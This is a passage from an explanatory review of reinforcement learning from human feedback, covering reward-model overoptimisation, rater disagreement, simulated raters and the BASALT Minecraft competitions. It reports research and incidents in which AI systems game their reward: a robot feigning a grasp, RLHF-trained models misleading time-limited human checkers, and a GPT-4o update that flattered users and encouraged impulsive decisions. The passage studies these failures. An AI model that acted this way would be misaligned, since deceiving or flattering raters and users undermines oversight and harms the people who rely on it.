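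They also tested feedback against a written objective more directly. ROUGE is a formula that scores a summary by the words it shares with a human-written one. When they selected summaries by ROUGE, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they selected by the reward model. ROUGE scores matched people's preferences in about 57% of comparisons between summaries from the imitating models, but in only about 50% for summaries from a feedback-trained model, which is no better than chance.

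The method became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and by 2024 it was the most popular way to turn a raw language model into an assistant.

Replacing a written objective with human feedback depends on three conditions, each of which has failed in practice. People have to judge behaviour better than they can specify it. Their judgements have to cover the kinds of behaviour that training eventually produces. The reward model also has to generalise, because it scores much behaviour that nobody has judged.

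### Behaviour that only looks right

In 2017, OpenAI described a simulated robot that was trained to grasp an object using people's comparisons of video clips. The people couldn't judge depth from a flat picture, so the robot learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, where it only appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers fixed this by drawing thick white lines in the scene to make depth easier to judge, which they could do because they knew what had gone wrong.

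The same thing could happen with text. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models to answer questions about long stories and solve programming problems. People had three minutes to check an answer or ten minutes to check a program. Training raised the rate at which people approved the output by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the output was hardly more likely to be correct. In one version of the story task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65%.

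However, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious faults in the experiment's code. The code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained the information needed to answer the question. The reward model was never given the story, so it could only reward arguments for sounding right. They repeated one of the three experiments with complete stories, a newer model and room to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared.

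They did not repeat the study with human judges, and they accept that training on feedback can create an incentive to mislead. Wen and colleagues' figures are therefore poor evidence about ordinary training, but better evidence of what a model learns when nothing in its training distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. That is a realistic worry for work that raters cannot check.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after feedback training, more than 80% of a model's responses got the top rating from an evaluator, an increase of 48%. On the Marketplace benchmark, the model also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, weasel words and paltering (misleading people with true statements).

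### Training beyond the reward model's range

Christiano and colleagues showed why human feedback needs to continue as the agent's behaviour changes. In one test with simulated raters, they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, and the reward model for the tennis-like game Pong learned only part of the objective. Some agents avoided losing points but never tried to score, so the same rally went on forever. When the comparisons continued throughout training, they included the new behaviour, and the reward model could be corrected.

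Even a reward model trained on many comparisons makes mistakes, and training an AI system against it can exploit them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how quickly this happens. Human raters would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model in their place. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised answers to score well on a small model and checked the results with the large one.

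One way to optimise is best-of-n: a language model writes n answers and the program keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. The true score, meaning the large model's, followed this curve:

true score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the distance from the starting model, measured as the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much the probabilities of different answers have changed. The constant α reflects the early gains, and β reflects how fast the reward model's errors offset them. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the true score peaks at 1.0 at a distance of 2, which means choosing from about 150 answers. At a distance of 3, or about 22,000 answers, it falls to 0.75. Gao and colleagues fitted the curve to data for up to 1,000 answers, and it also predicted the results for up to 60,000.

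Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, d × (α − β × log d), but had to move much further from the starting model to gain or lose as much.

The fall in the true score suggests that the reward model systematically overrates certain unusual answers, just as the courier company's score overrated thrown parcels. Simple random errors would not explain the fall. If half the variation in predicted reward were such noise, half of every predicted gain would still be real, and the true score would keep rising.

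Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Penalising drift, as Stiennon and colleagues did, had the same effect on the true score as stopping early. They had already seen a similar pattern with real raters. As they optimised harder against an early reward model, people liked the summaries more at first and then less, until higher predicted scores meant worse summaries.

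The newest measurements suggest that more data is an expensive cure. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on how much any training method can gain from comparisons:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is how much the answers vary in quality, K is the divergence that the developer allows (d² in Gao and colleagues' terms), M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. More comparisons therefore don't help if the model isn't allowed to diverge enough to use them, and allowing more divergence than the comparisons can support brings no gain and makes over-optimisation more likely.

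Because of the logarithm and the square root, extra comparisons soon add little. If data is the bottleneck and p is close to 1, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by less than a quarter. The derivation assumes that a comparison gives no information about answers outside the pair, whereas real reward models generalise between similar answers. Even so, Aouad and colleagues found that a curve of this shape accounted for 97–99% of the variation in their results when they used a 70-billion-parameter model as the rater and trained much smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of its choices.

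Both studies define the rater's judgments as correct, so they measure only how far a reward model departs from those judgments. If people prefer wrong answers, a reward model that matches them perfectly will also score those answers higher.

### The update that flattered its users

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

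The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The problem also got through testing. The small group of users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it, and OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company relied on the users' reaction, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

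People's approval therefore misled OpenAI twice, in training and in testing. A thumbs-up shows that somebody liked an answer when they read it, but not whether they later regretted acting on it. Recommender systems have the same difficulty with wellbeing. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not say how much each change had contributed, so the ratings may have been only a small part of the cause.

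*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how a slight preference for agreement can grow during training. In the paper's idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(s × reward), where s is the strength of the training, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose a model at first endorses a user's false belief in 20% of its answers, and the reward model gives each of those answers one point more than an answer that corrects the user. The share rises to about 40% with s = 1, 65% with s = 2 and 83% with s = 3. If the corrections scored one point more instead, the same training would make the model more truthful.

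They then tested publicly available reward models on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts. On 30–40% of the questions, the answers that agreed with the user had a higher average reward. Choosing the highest-reward answer out of n made the model more sycophantic on those questions and less so on the others, as the theory predicts. The model wrote these answers under instructions to agree or to correct, so the percentage may differ for answers it gives without them.

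Shapira and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. Developers would need a reliable way to detect such answers, and a model could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the question rates the answer, as with ChatGPT's thumbs-up button, because that person may hold the false belief. They have not tested the conjecture, but if it is right, it would be a reason to rely more on independent raters.

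### When raters disagree

Careful raters often disagree, even when judging something as uncontroversial as summaries of Reddit posts. Stiennon and colleagues trained their raters and monitored their work, and the raters agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons. The researchers agreed with each other on 73%.

The Bradley-Terry formula treats disagreement as a sign that two options are close in quality. Suppose 60 out of 100 diners always prefer runny scrambled eggs and 40 always prefer firm ones. The reward model will score runny eggs log(60/40) ≈ 0.4 points higher. It would give the same scores if all 100 diners were nearly indifferent and chose runny eggs 60% of the time. In both cases, a system trained hard enough on this reward will serve runny eggs to everybody. That is fine for the nearly indifferent diners, but in the first group it gives 40 people eggs they like less.

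More raters would only measure the 60–40 split more precisely. The developer can let the system learn each diner's taste, but some choices have to be the same for everyone, and for those somebody has to decide whose preferences count. OpenAI conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the GPT-4o update, that no single default could suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. Stiennon and colleagues argue that where people may disagree about the right behaviour, researchers' own judgements are probably the wrong standard, and that developers should hire raters from the groups the system affects.

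### Where the specification goes

Raters also need to know what they are judging, so somebody still has to describe the objective. Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors a one- or two-sentence description. For a four-legged robot, they asked people to prefer clips in which it was "standing upright". The task's written reward already included a bonus for staying upright, but the human judgements worked better. People knew, without being given a definition, what the phrase meant for a robot that was stumbling or halfway through a turn.

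Raters needed more explanation to judge summaries. In an earlier project, they had liked summaries that copied sentences from the text, but the researchers had thought these were poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore defined a good summary as one that faithfully conveys the post to somebody who can't read the original. They gave the raters detailed instructions, answered their questions in a chat room and sent them regular feedback. All of this is specification, but the raters could ask what an instruction meant and use common sense in cases it didn't cover.

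Feedback therefore makes it much easier to convey an objective that can't be written down, but the developer still has to make other choices that affect the result. These include who the raters are, what instructions they get, how long they may take over each judgement, and which behaviour they see. Developers who combine several signals also have to weigh them against each other. The signals OpenAI lists for ChatGPT include whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. Nobody has a formula for setting those weights, just as nobody has one for deciding how many seconds of delay are worth accepting to avoid scuffing a wall.

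Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' advice about written rewards also applies to learned ones. The comparisons are evidence of what certain people wanted, given certain instructions, in the situations they saw. In a very different situation, the reward model may provide no useful information about what people want, just as Alice's function provided none about lava.

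## Why were games with known scores a poor test of learning from people?

Researchers who invent a way to learn from human feedback need to check whether their agents have learned the right objective. Before 2021, they usually did this with tasks that already had a score, such as Atari games or robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. They hid the score from the agent, trained the agent on comparisons or demonstrations, and then used the score to grade it. Christiano and colleagues tested their method mostly this way.

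Shah and colleagues point out that these game benchmarks were often designed to be hard for reinforcement learning, and that an agent may be able to tell from the environment itself what it is supposed to do. An agent that never sees the score may therefore earn a high one without needing the human feedback.

### High scores without any feedback

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on 48 Atari games with no score and no feedback. Each agent learned to predict what it would see next, and its only reward was the size of its prediction error, so training favoured situations it could not yet predict. The researchers call this curiosity. One version outscored random play in 75% of the games and another in 70%.

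In Breakout, for example, the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks. The pattern of bricks becomes harder to predict as more disappear, but running out of lives brings back the full wall, which the agent has seen many times. A curious agent therefore keeps hitting bricks and avoids dying, and so scores points. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers are good at guiding players through a task.

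Random play is a low standard, and curious agents fell below it in a few games, such as Ice Hockey. In some others, they scored about as well as agents trained on the score, so a high score in those games is weak evidence that an agent learned anything from people.

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, found a similar problem with Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot from the backflip experiment. They used a method in which a second network, the discriminator, compares the agent's behaviour with an expert's demonstrations. It estimates the probability D that a given step came from the expert, and the agent's reward for that step is:

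reward = −log(1 − D)

They left the discriminator untrained, so D was 0.5 at every step and the reward was always −log 0.5 ≈ 0.69. This constant contains no information about the task, but the episode ends when Hopper falls, so the agent earns more by staying upright. The agent scored about 1,000 points, roughly a third of the expert's score and more than behavioural cloning achieved with real demonstrations. Hopper's score includes one point for every step without a fall, and an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps. In a 2021 issue of his *Alignment Newsletter*, Shah describes this policy as standing still.

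The same formula did badly when the agent had to finish quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to reach for a block in as few steps as possible. This time they trained the discriminator properly, on 600 human demonstrations, but the agent still failed completely because every extra step earned a positive reward, so it gained by delaying. A method can therefore do well on Hopper partly because its formula happens to favour survival.

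Shah also argues that Pong is a poor test of whether an agent can learn a goal, because the player can only hit the ball back or lose the point, which leaves few goals to learn. That argument is slightly too harsh, since an agent can also keep a rally going forever, as some of Christiano and colleagues' agents did. In Hopper, the expert scored three times what standing still earns, so an agent still had something to learn. But a researcher needs to know how much an agent would score without feedback before crediting the feedback with the result.

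### When the recordings are enough

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, made this comparison for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings without acting in the environment. They replaced the reward for every recorded step with zero, or with the average reward in the recordings, and trained agents as usual. These are four of their results:

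| Recordings | True reward | Average everywhere | Zero everywhere | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot, medium skill | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 |
| Hopper, medium skill | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 |
| Hopper, expert | 572 | 617 | 428 | 18 |
| Medium-sized maze | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 |

They measured how much the true reward mattered by comparing its result with the best and worst of the other three columns:

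loss = (true − best of the others) / (true − worst of the others)

The loss counts as zero if one of the others beats the true reward. The loss is 2.5% for the running robot and 86% for the maze. Only five of the 17 sets of recordings had a loss of 20% or more.

When the reward is zero everywhere, the learning algorithm used for these results copies the recorded actions. This works well if the recordings show somebody doing the task competently. But the maze recordings show a ball travelling to random places, so the agent needs a reward to learn where to go.

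The Hopper results are less convincing than they look. None of the scores is much above the 1,000 points that standing still can earn. The algorithm did poorly with every reward, which may be why the choice of reward made little difference.

Shin and colleagues also designed tasks for which copying would not be enough. In one, the agent had to circle an open maze anticlockwise, although no recording contained a complete lap. Six volunteers each compared pairs of short clips, and all six taught the agent to do this.

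### Tuning on a score that nobody will have

Every learning method has settings, such as the size of the network or how far each example changes it. Researchers often try many combinations and keep the one with the highest hidden score. *A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* (2024), for example, describes an automated search that chose each algorithm's settings by maximising the environment's reward.

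Shah argues that this may make methods for learning from feedback look better than they are. Someone who wants a robot to clear the table has no hidden score for comparing twenty versions of the robot. Somebody would have to watch all twenty, and the usual count of comparisons or demonstrations does not include that effort.

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, found that their method was sensitive to all its noise settings, which control how strongly it reacts to each new answer. Its predictions improved for a few comparisons and then steadily got worse if it reacted too strongly, and it barely learned if it reacted too weakly.

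### Demonstrations made by machines

Researchers often save time by training an agent on the true score and using its behaviour as the expert demonstrations. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) tested whether these demonstrations are a good substitute for human ones. They trained more than 500,000 agents with different versions of the discriminator method. They had both kinds of demonstration for two tasks, which were using a simulated hand to open a door and to hammer a nail.

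The best version depended on whether people or machines had made the demonstrations. The formula −log(1 − D) worked best with human demonstrations, while log D − log(1 − D) did better with machine-made ones. Showing the discriminator the expert's actions as well as the resulting situations usually helped with machine-made demonstrations but made results worse with human ones.

People sometimes pause to think, and they may act differently when they meet the same situation again. They also decided when they had finished, whereas the agent always had to act for exactly 200 steps.

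Orsini and colleagues acknowledge that two tasks are not many, and they suspect that some of the hammering demonstrations were failures. The hidden score may also explain part of the difference, because it was highest when the door was fully open, and people sometimes stopped slightly earlier. An agent that copied them faithfully would lose points.

### Raters made of code

A simulated rater is a program that compares two clips by their hidden returns and picks the higher one. It never gets tired or changes its mind, so Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark with less reliable raters. Besides the perfect rater, it has five kinds:

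- **Random:** chooses with the probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula, so it often gets close calls wrong.
- **Mistaken:** gives the wrong answer 10% of the time.
- **Skipping:** refuses to choose when both clips are poor.
- **Tied:** calls two clips equal when their returns are close.
- **Short-sighted:** gives each step 10% less weight than the one after it, so a step ten places before the end counts only about a third as much as the last.

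Lee and colleagues tested two leading algorithms on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both algorithms did fairly well with raters that gave correct answers, but often did poorly with raters that gave random or mistaken ones. Letting raters skip or declare a tie did not necessarily hurt, and on the harder walking task it led to better results than a perfect rater that always had to choose.

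The benchmark therefore revealed a weakness that tests with perfect raters had missed. But Lee and colleagues chose the flaws themselves and tested them one at a time, without comparing them with people's mistakes. Researchers still use this approach. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) describes scripted raters whose noise, modelled on B-Pref's, changes 16% or 28% of their answers.

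### How real raters differ

Most of these flaws are departures from a hidden score that the rater is assumed to share, but people may want something that the score leaves out. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) asked the person who had written the task's reward function to compare 1,000 pairs of clips of a simulated drone flying loops. The function rewarded speed around a circle and penalised sideways drift and jerky commands. Excluding ties, the person's choices matched the function only 60.7% of the time, whereas B-Pref's mistaken rater would match it 90% of the time and a coin toss 50%.

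Merk and colleagues attribute the disagreement to qualities such as smoothness and timing that the function did not capture. With only one rater, it is hard to separate taste from error. But the rater's choices were good enough to train a policy that flew the loops on a real drone.

Two other small studies found similar differences. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers could see each clip's return, yet in some comparisons most of them preferred the clip with the lower return because the other looked clumsy. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight participants often gave different ratings to clips with similar returns.

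These disagreements do not always lead to worse agents. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares scripted raters with people on seven sets of recordings. The agents' average score was 78.6 with scripted raters and 75.5 with people. Five of the results were about the same or slightly better with people, but the two for a walking robot were 7 and 17 points lower. The agents were graded on the hidden score, so some of that drop may be because people preferred a different way of walking.

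Simulated raters can also mislead researchers about which methods are worth using. Zhou and Biyik compared five methods for choosing which pairs of clips to show the rater. Three of the five led to significantly faster learning than choosing pairs at random when the answers were simulated, but none did when the answers came from crowdworkers. Lee and colleagues had also found that choosing pairs carefully helped on their harder walking task, but only with simulated raters.

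Developers of language-model agents now face a similar problem, because many of their tests use another language model to play the user. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate on retail tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulations made agents look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones than tests with people in four countries did. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 tasks and found that the simulated users were more cooperative and gave more generous ratings.

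### What these tests are still good for

Lee and colleagues defend simulation mainly for its speed. Merk and colleagues' session with a human rater took 4 hours and 43 minutes, including training. Testing two algorithms on four tasks with six raters, ten times per combination, would require 480 runs and take more than 2,200 hours at that pace. Simulated raters also let other researchers repeat an experiment under the same conditions, whereas a new group of people might choose differently.

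A known objective also helps researchers find the cause of a failure. If an agent trained by people behaves badly, the cause may be bad judgements or an algorithm that learned badly from good ones. With a simulated rater, a researcher can make every answer correct, then make 10% of them wrong and measure how much worse the agent becomes.

This makes simulation a good way to debug a method and study particular kinds of error. The results on demonstrations and on the choice of clips show that it is less reliable for choosing between methods. The main claim for human feedback is that it works when nobody can write down the objective. Simulation cannot test this, because a simulated rater needs a written objective to produce its answers. For BASALT, Shah and colleagues therefore chose Minecraft tasks that had no score.

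## How does BASALT imitate deployment, and what did its competitions find?

Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) designed BASALT (Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks) to put researchers in the position of someone who wants an AI system for a real job but has no formula for measuring success. BASALT ran as a competition in 2021 and 2022 at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and researchers still use its tasks.

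### Four tasks described in words

In the video game Minecraft, players explore a world of blocks, most of which they can dig up and use to build. They pursue all sorts of goals, so an agent can't tell from the game alone what somebody wants it to do. The organisers chose four goals and described each in a short text. The table summarises the 2022 versions.

| Task | Starting point | What the text asks for | Time limit |
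|---|---|---|---|
| Find a cave | Grassland, with no equipment | Get inside a cave without digging down to it | 3 minutes |
| Make a waterfall | Mountains, with a bucket of water and tools | Make a beautiful waterfall, then take a scenic picture of it | 5 minutes |
| Pen animals | A village, with fences, gates and animal feed | Build a pen next to a house and get at least two animals of one kind into it, without harming the village | 5 minutes |
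| Build a house | A village, with building materials | Build a house in the style of the village, in an appropriate place, without harming the village, then give a tour | 12 minutes |

The agent decides when it has finished. Minecraft has no camera, so whatever the agent is looking at when it ends the waterfall task counts as its picture.

A program that recognises a beautiful waterfall or a house that suits its village would be hard to write. According to the documentation of MineRL, the software that connects agents to Minecraft, the agent building the house starts with 30 kinds of item, from sandstone to packed ice. Villages in deserts, forests and snow look different, so the agent has to look around before it knows which materials to use. The ban on harming the village is a side constraint. The task text, reproduced in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto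 and colleagues, 2023), gives a few examples of harm, such as damaging farms and attacking villagers, and leaves the rest to common sense.

A team's final score was its average over the four tasks. The organisers hoped this would favour methods that work on many tasks over tricks that work on one.

### Any method, but no looking inside the game

Teams could build their agents however they liked, even by writing a reward function by hand. Shah and colleagues reasoned that developers face no restrictions on how they build AI systems in the real world. Shah adds that benchmarks like Atari have to ban hand-written rewards, presumably because a researcher could just write down the game's score as the reward. BASALT needed no such ban if its tasks were as hard to specify as the organisers believed.

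However, teams could not take any information from the game beyond what the organisers supplied. Minecraft keeps an exact record of every block and animal, whereas a robot in a real kitchen has no such record of the plates. The ban also covered training, so a team could not, for example, reward the agent using the game's record of whether it was in a village, even if the finished agent saw only the screen.

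To enforce this, the organisers read the code of the top entries and retrained those agents. For the retraining, each team had up to four days of computing and ten hours of live human feedback to divide among the four tasks, according to *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022). These limits were partly meant to keep the competition from simply being won by whoever could afford the largest network and the most feedback. Teams also received recordings of people doing the tasks.

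### Why people had to judge

If a program could score waterfalls, a team could use its scores as the reward during training, and the task would have a written reward function. Shah therefore argues that a task that is hard to specify can't be evaluated automatically, so BASALT used human judgement as the standard.

Shah acknowledged a gap in this argument in reply to a reader. The organisers, unlike the teams, could read the game's internal records, so they could have scored agents with a program that the teams were not allowed to copy. For example, such a program could confirm that two sheep were standing inside a closed fence. The organisers considered tasks of this kind but did not think of any that they liked as much as the ones they chose.

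Human judging is expensive and somewhat inconsistent, and it doesn't always show why an agent scored poorly. Shah and colleagues expected judging to cost about $100 per submission, so they planned to pay for it only after the deadline. Until then, teams in 2021 had a public leaderboard based on video comparisons by other teams and volunteers. It had too few comparisons to be reliable, and the final ranking was completely different.

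Without a reward function, teams also struggled to tell for themselves whether a change had helped. In their retrospective, Shah and colleagues suspect that both problems discouraged people from entering. Anyone who trains a system for a job with no written objective has the same trouble, so the contest was quite realistic in this respect.

### Turning pairs of videos into scores

A rater read the task, watched videos of two agents attempting it in the same world, and either said which had done better or called a draw. TrueSkill, a system for rating players in games, turned these answers into a rating for each agent on each task. The rating has an average, which estimates the agent's skill, and a standard deviation, which measures how uncertain that estimate is. A win raises the average more if the opponent had a high rating, and the standard deviation shrinks as comparisons accumulate. In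 2021, a fairly stable ranking took thousands of comparisons, and the standard deviation for a typical agent was still about 0.7.

The organisers then put the four tasks on a common scale:

normalised score = (x − μ) / max(σ, 1)

Here x is the agent's rating on a task, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the agents' ratings on that task. Dividing by σ stops a task from dominating the average just because its ratings are spread widely. The floor of 1 is for tasks on which everybody did about equally well. Suppose four teams get these ratings on two tasks:

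| Team | Caves | Houses | Average without the floor | Average with the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22 | 25.3 | 0 | −0.52 |
| B | 24 | 25.1 | 0 | −0.17 |
| C | 26 | 24.9 | 0 | 0.17 |
| D | 28 | 24.7 | 0 | 0.52 |

The mean is 25 on both tasks, but σ is 2.24 for caves and 0.22 for houses. Without the floor, D's 6-point lead over A on caves and A's 0.6-point lead over D on houses both become 2.68. These leads cancel, and all four teams tie. But A's lead on houses could easily be luck, since each rating is uncertain by about 0.7. With the floor, that lead stays at 0.6, and D wins.

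The floor affected the 2021 results. On the house task, the ten teams and the organisers' baseline all scored within 0.30 of each other.

These scores are meaningful only within one group of agents, so a score of 0.5 in 2021 could represent a very different level of skill from a score of 0.5 in 2022.

### 2021: a narrow win

Ten teams submitted agents for all four tasks. The organisers' baseline used behavioural cloning, which copies the actions in the recordings. It learned to walk up to waterfalls but seldom made one, presumably because pouring water is a tiny fraction of what people do in the recordings.

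| Entry | Average | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIROS | 0.67 | −0.23 | 2.81 | 0.15 | −0.06 |
| obsidian | 0.61 | 1.07 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| NotYourRL | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 1.59 | 0.03 |
| Baseline | −0.21 | −0.26 | −0.43 | −0.04 | −0.12 |

The winning team, KAIROS, came from a US Army laboratory and two universities, and described its agent in *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021). The team tried pure imitation, but it did not work well with so few recordings and so little computing. They therefore combined learned parts with a hand-written state machine, a set of rules for choosing which routine to run and when to switch.

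People labelled 81,888 images with features such as "cave in view" or "animals inside the pen", and the team trained a classifier on the labels to help the state machine recognise what was on the screen. A second network learned from the human recordings how to walk around, and the team wrote the rest by hand. On the waterfall task, the agent used the learned network to climb a mountain, then followed scripts to pour the water, walk to a good viewpoint and take the picture. For pens and houses, the scripts repeated building actions from the recordings.

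The agent had no access to its position in the game, so it estimated this from its own key presses. A walking player covers about 0.216 metres per frame. When the agent pushed against a wall, the estimate kept changing even though the agent was stationary.

Goecks and colleagues also asked seven people to compare this agent with three alternatives. Over 268 comparisons, human players got a TrueSkill rating of 32.6, the winning agent 25.5, a version that explored at random instead of using the learned network 24.2, and behavioural cloning 20.3. The learned network may have added little, because the winning agent was only 1.3 points ahead of the random version and the standard deviations were between 1.4 and 1.9.

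On the waterfall task, the agent got a slightly higher rating than the human players, 26.5 to 24.4, but this difference could also be due to chance. The human videos came from the contest's recordings, and some of the players had not completed the task.

The obsidian team trained its agent on the recordings and the agent's own practice, without writing scripts for the tasks. It used an algorithm that infers which actions the demonstrators valued. The network also had a memory, which helped the agent stay near a finished waterfall and end the task there.

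The NotYourRL team tried a reward model of the kind that Christiano and colleagues had used, but had no time to collect human judgements, so it labelled pairs of clips automatically. It ranked clips of a person above clips of the agent, clips of the agent above clips of a random player, and later clips above earlier ones. The reward model predicted these labels with over 80% accuracy on all four tasks, but training the agent with it brought no visible improvement. The team left it out and submitted an agent trained by imitation.

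The team suspected that the labels contained too little information about the task. A model can probably predict most of them by recognising who is playing, without learning what makes a good waterfall. The 80% therefore measured agreement with a proxy, and the team had to watch the agent play to discover that it was of little use.

About 80% of the raters' judgements in 2021 were draws, according to Milani and colleagues. Shah and colleagues say a second round of judging could plausibly have put the top three in a different order. None of the three used live human feedback.

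### 2022: scripts win clearly

For the second contest, teams could start from VPT, an OpenAI model that had learned to play Minecraft with a keyboard and mouse, mostly from online videos. VPT could already navigate the game world. The organisers also supplied hundreds of hours of new recordings. Alongside the teams' entries, judges also evaluated two expert players and an agent that pressed keys at random.

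| Entry | Average | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert player 2 | 2.43 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 |
| Expert player 1 | 2.17 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 |
| GoUp | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 |
| UniTeam | 0.13 | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Behavioural cloning baseline | −0.32 | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 |
| KAIROS | −0.36 | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 |
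| Random agent | −1.35 | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 |

The winner, GoUp, used much the same approach as KAIROS had in 2021. Its agent used a version of VPT to move around and detectors trained on about 26,000 labelled images to look for a target, such as a cave or a flat piece of ground. Scripts then completed the task. The script for building a house had separate routines for pillars, walls and doors.

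UniTeam came second with an agent that searched the recordings for the moment most like the current one and copied what the player did next. It searched again when the two situations became too different, or after 128 steps (about six seconds).

The baseline was a version of VPT trained to copy the new recordings. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) attributes part of the baseline's difficulty to its short memory. It could use only a short stretch of recent images, which made plans with several stages hard to follow.

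In 2022, KAIROS dropped its scripts and trained its agent as the organisers had hoped, by having it imitate the recordings and learn from a reward model based on people's live comparisons of its videos. The agent scored −0.36, about the same as the baseline. Another team, KABasalt, aimed for a similar approach but mainly managed to get the necessary software to work together. It scored −0.38.

These results are weak evidence against learning from comparisons, because the budget was so small. The contest's own raters took about five minutes per comparison. At that speed, ten hours would give about 117 comparisons across all four tasks. People can compare shorter clips faster. Christiano and colleagues collected 900 comparisons for the backflip in under an hour, but a clip of one or two seconds shows little of how a house is turning out. The organisers also retrained the finalists' agents on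 a single graphics processor of a type that was already eight years old.

The share of draws fell to 28% for caves, 31% for waterfalls and 44% for pens and houses. Milani and colleagues saw better agents than the year before, but they caution that the raters had changed too. A small group of hired contractors judged the 2021 contest, whereas the 2022 organisers used 65 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. These workers had to pass a test of basic Minecraft knowledge and justify each choice in writing, and the organisers discarded 417 poor answers. Some comparisons may also have been easier because they involved an expert or the random agent.

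### What the raters noticed

The organisers published the new recordings and judgements in BEDD. It contains 13,928 videos of people doing the tasks, totalling 361 hours, and 3,049 comparisons from the 2022 judging. The comparisons took 273 hours of work and cost $14,849. They cover 17 agents, including the two experts, so a researcher can compare a new agent with these 17 without paying to compare the 17 with each other again.

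Raters also answered specific questions about each pair, such as which agent had chosen the better location. Milani and colleagues found that GoUp made waterfalls almost as reliably as the experts, but was much worse at choosing a place and taking a good picture, which a check for flowing water would have missed. In the cave task, GoUp was reasonably good at reaching places where caves were likely but often failed to find one, perhaps because its detector was poor.

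They suggest using the random agent to check whether raters' answers make sense. It should do badly on every question except the one about harm, because it hardly does anything and so, like the parked car in Knox and colleagues' audit, rarely breaks anything.

The organisers needed proxies of their own to describe so many recordings. They count a recording as a success if the player ended the task deliberately, and 95% pass. This includes one player who quit within two seconds, probably by mistake. In 67 other recordings, the player found a cave but kept exploring without ending the task. Milani and colleagues also use mouse clicks as a rough measure of how many blocks a player has placed. They suggest that developers track such figures during training but warn against using them as a reward, because an agent could easily exploit them, for instance by clicking thousands of times without building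 anything.

### Newer agents on the same tasks

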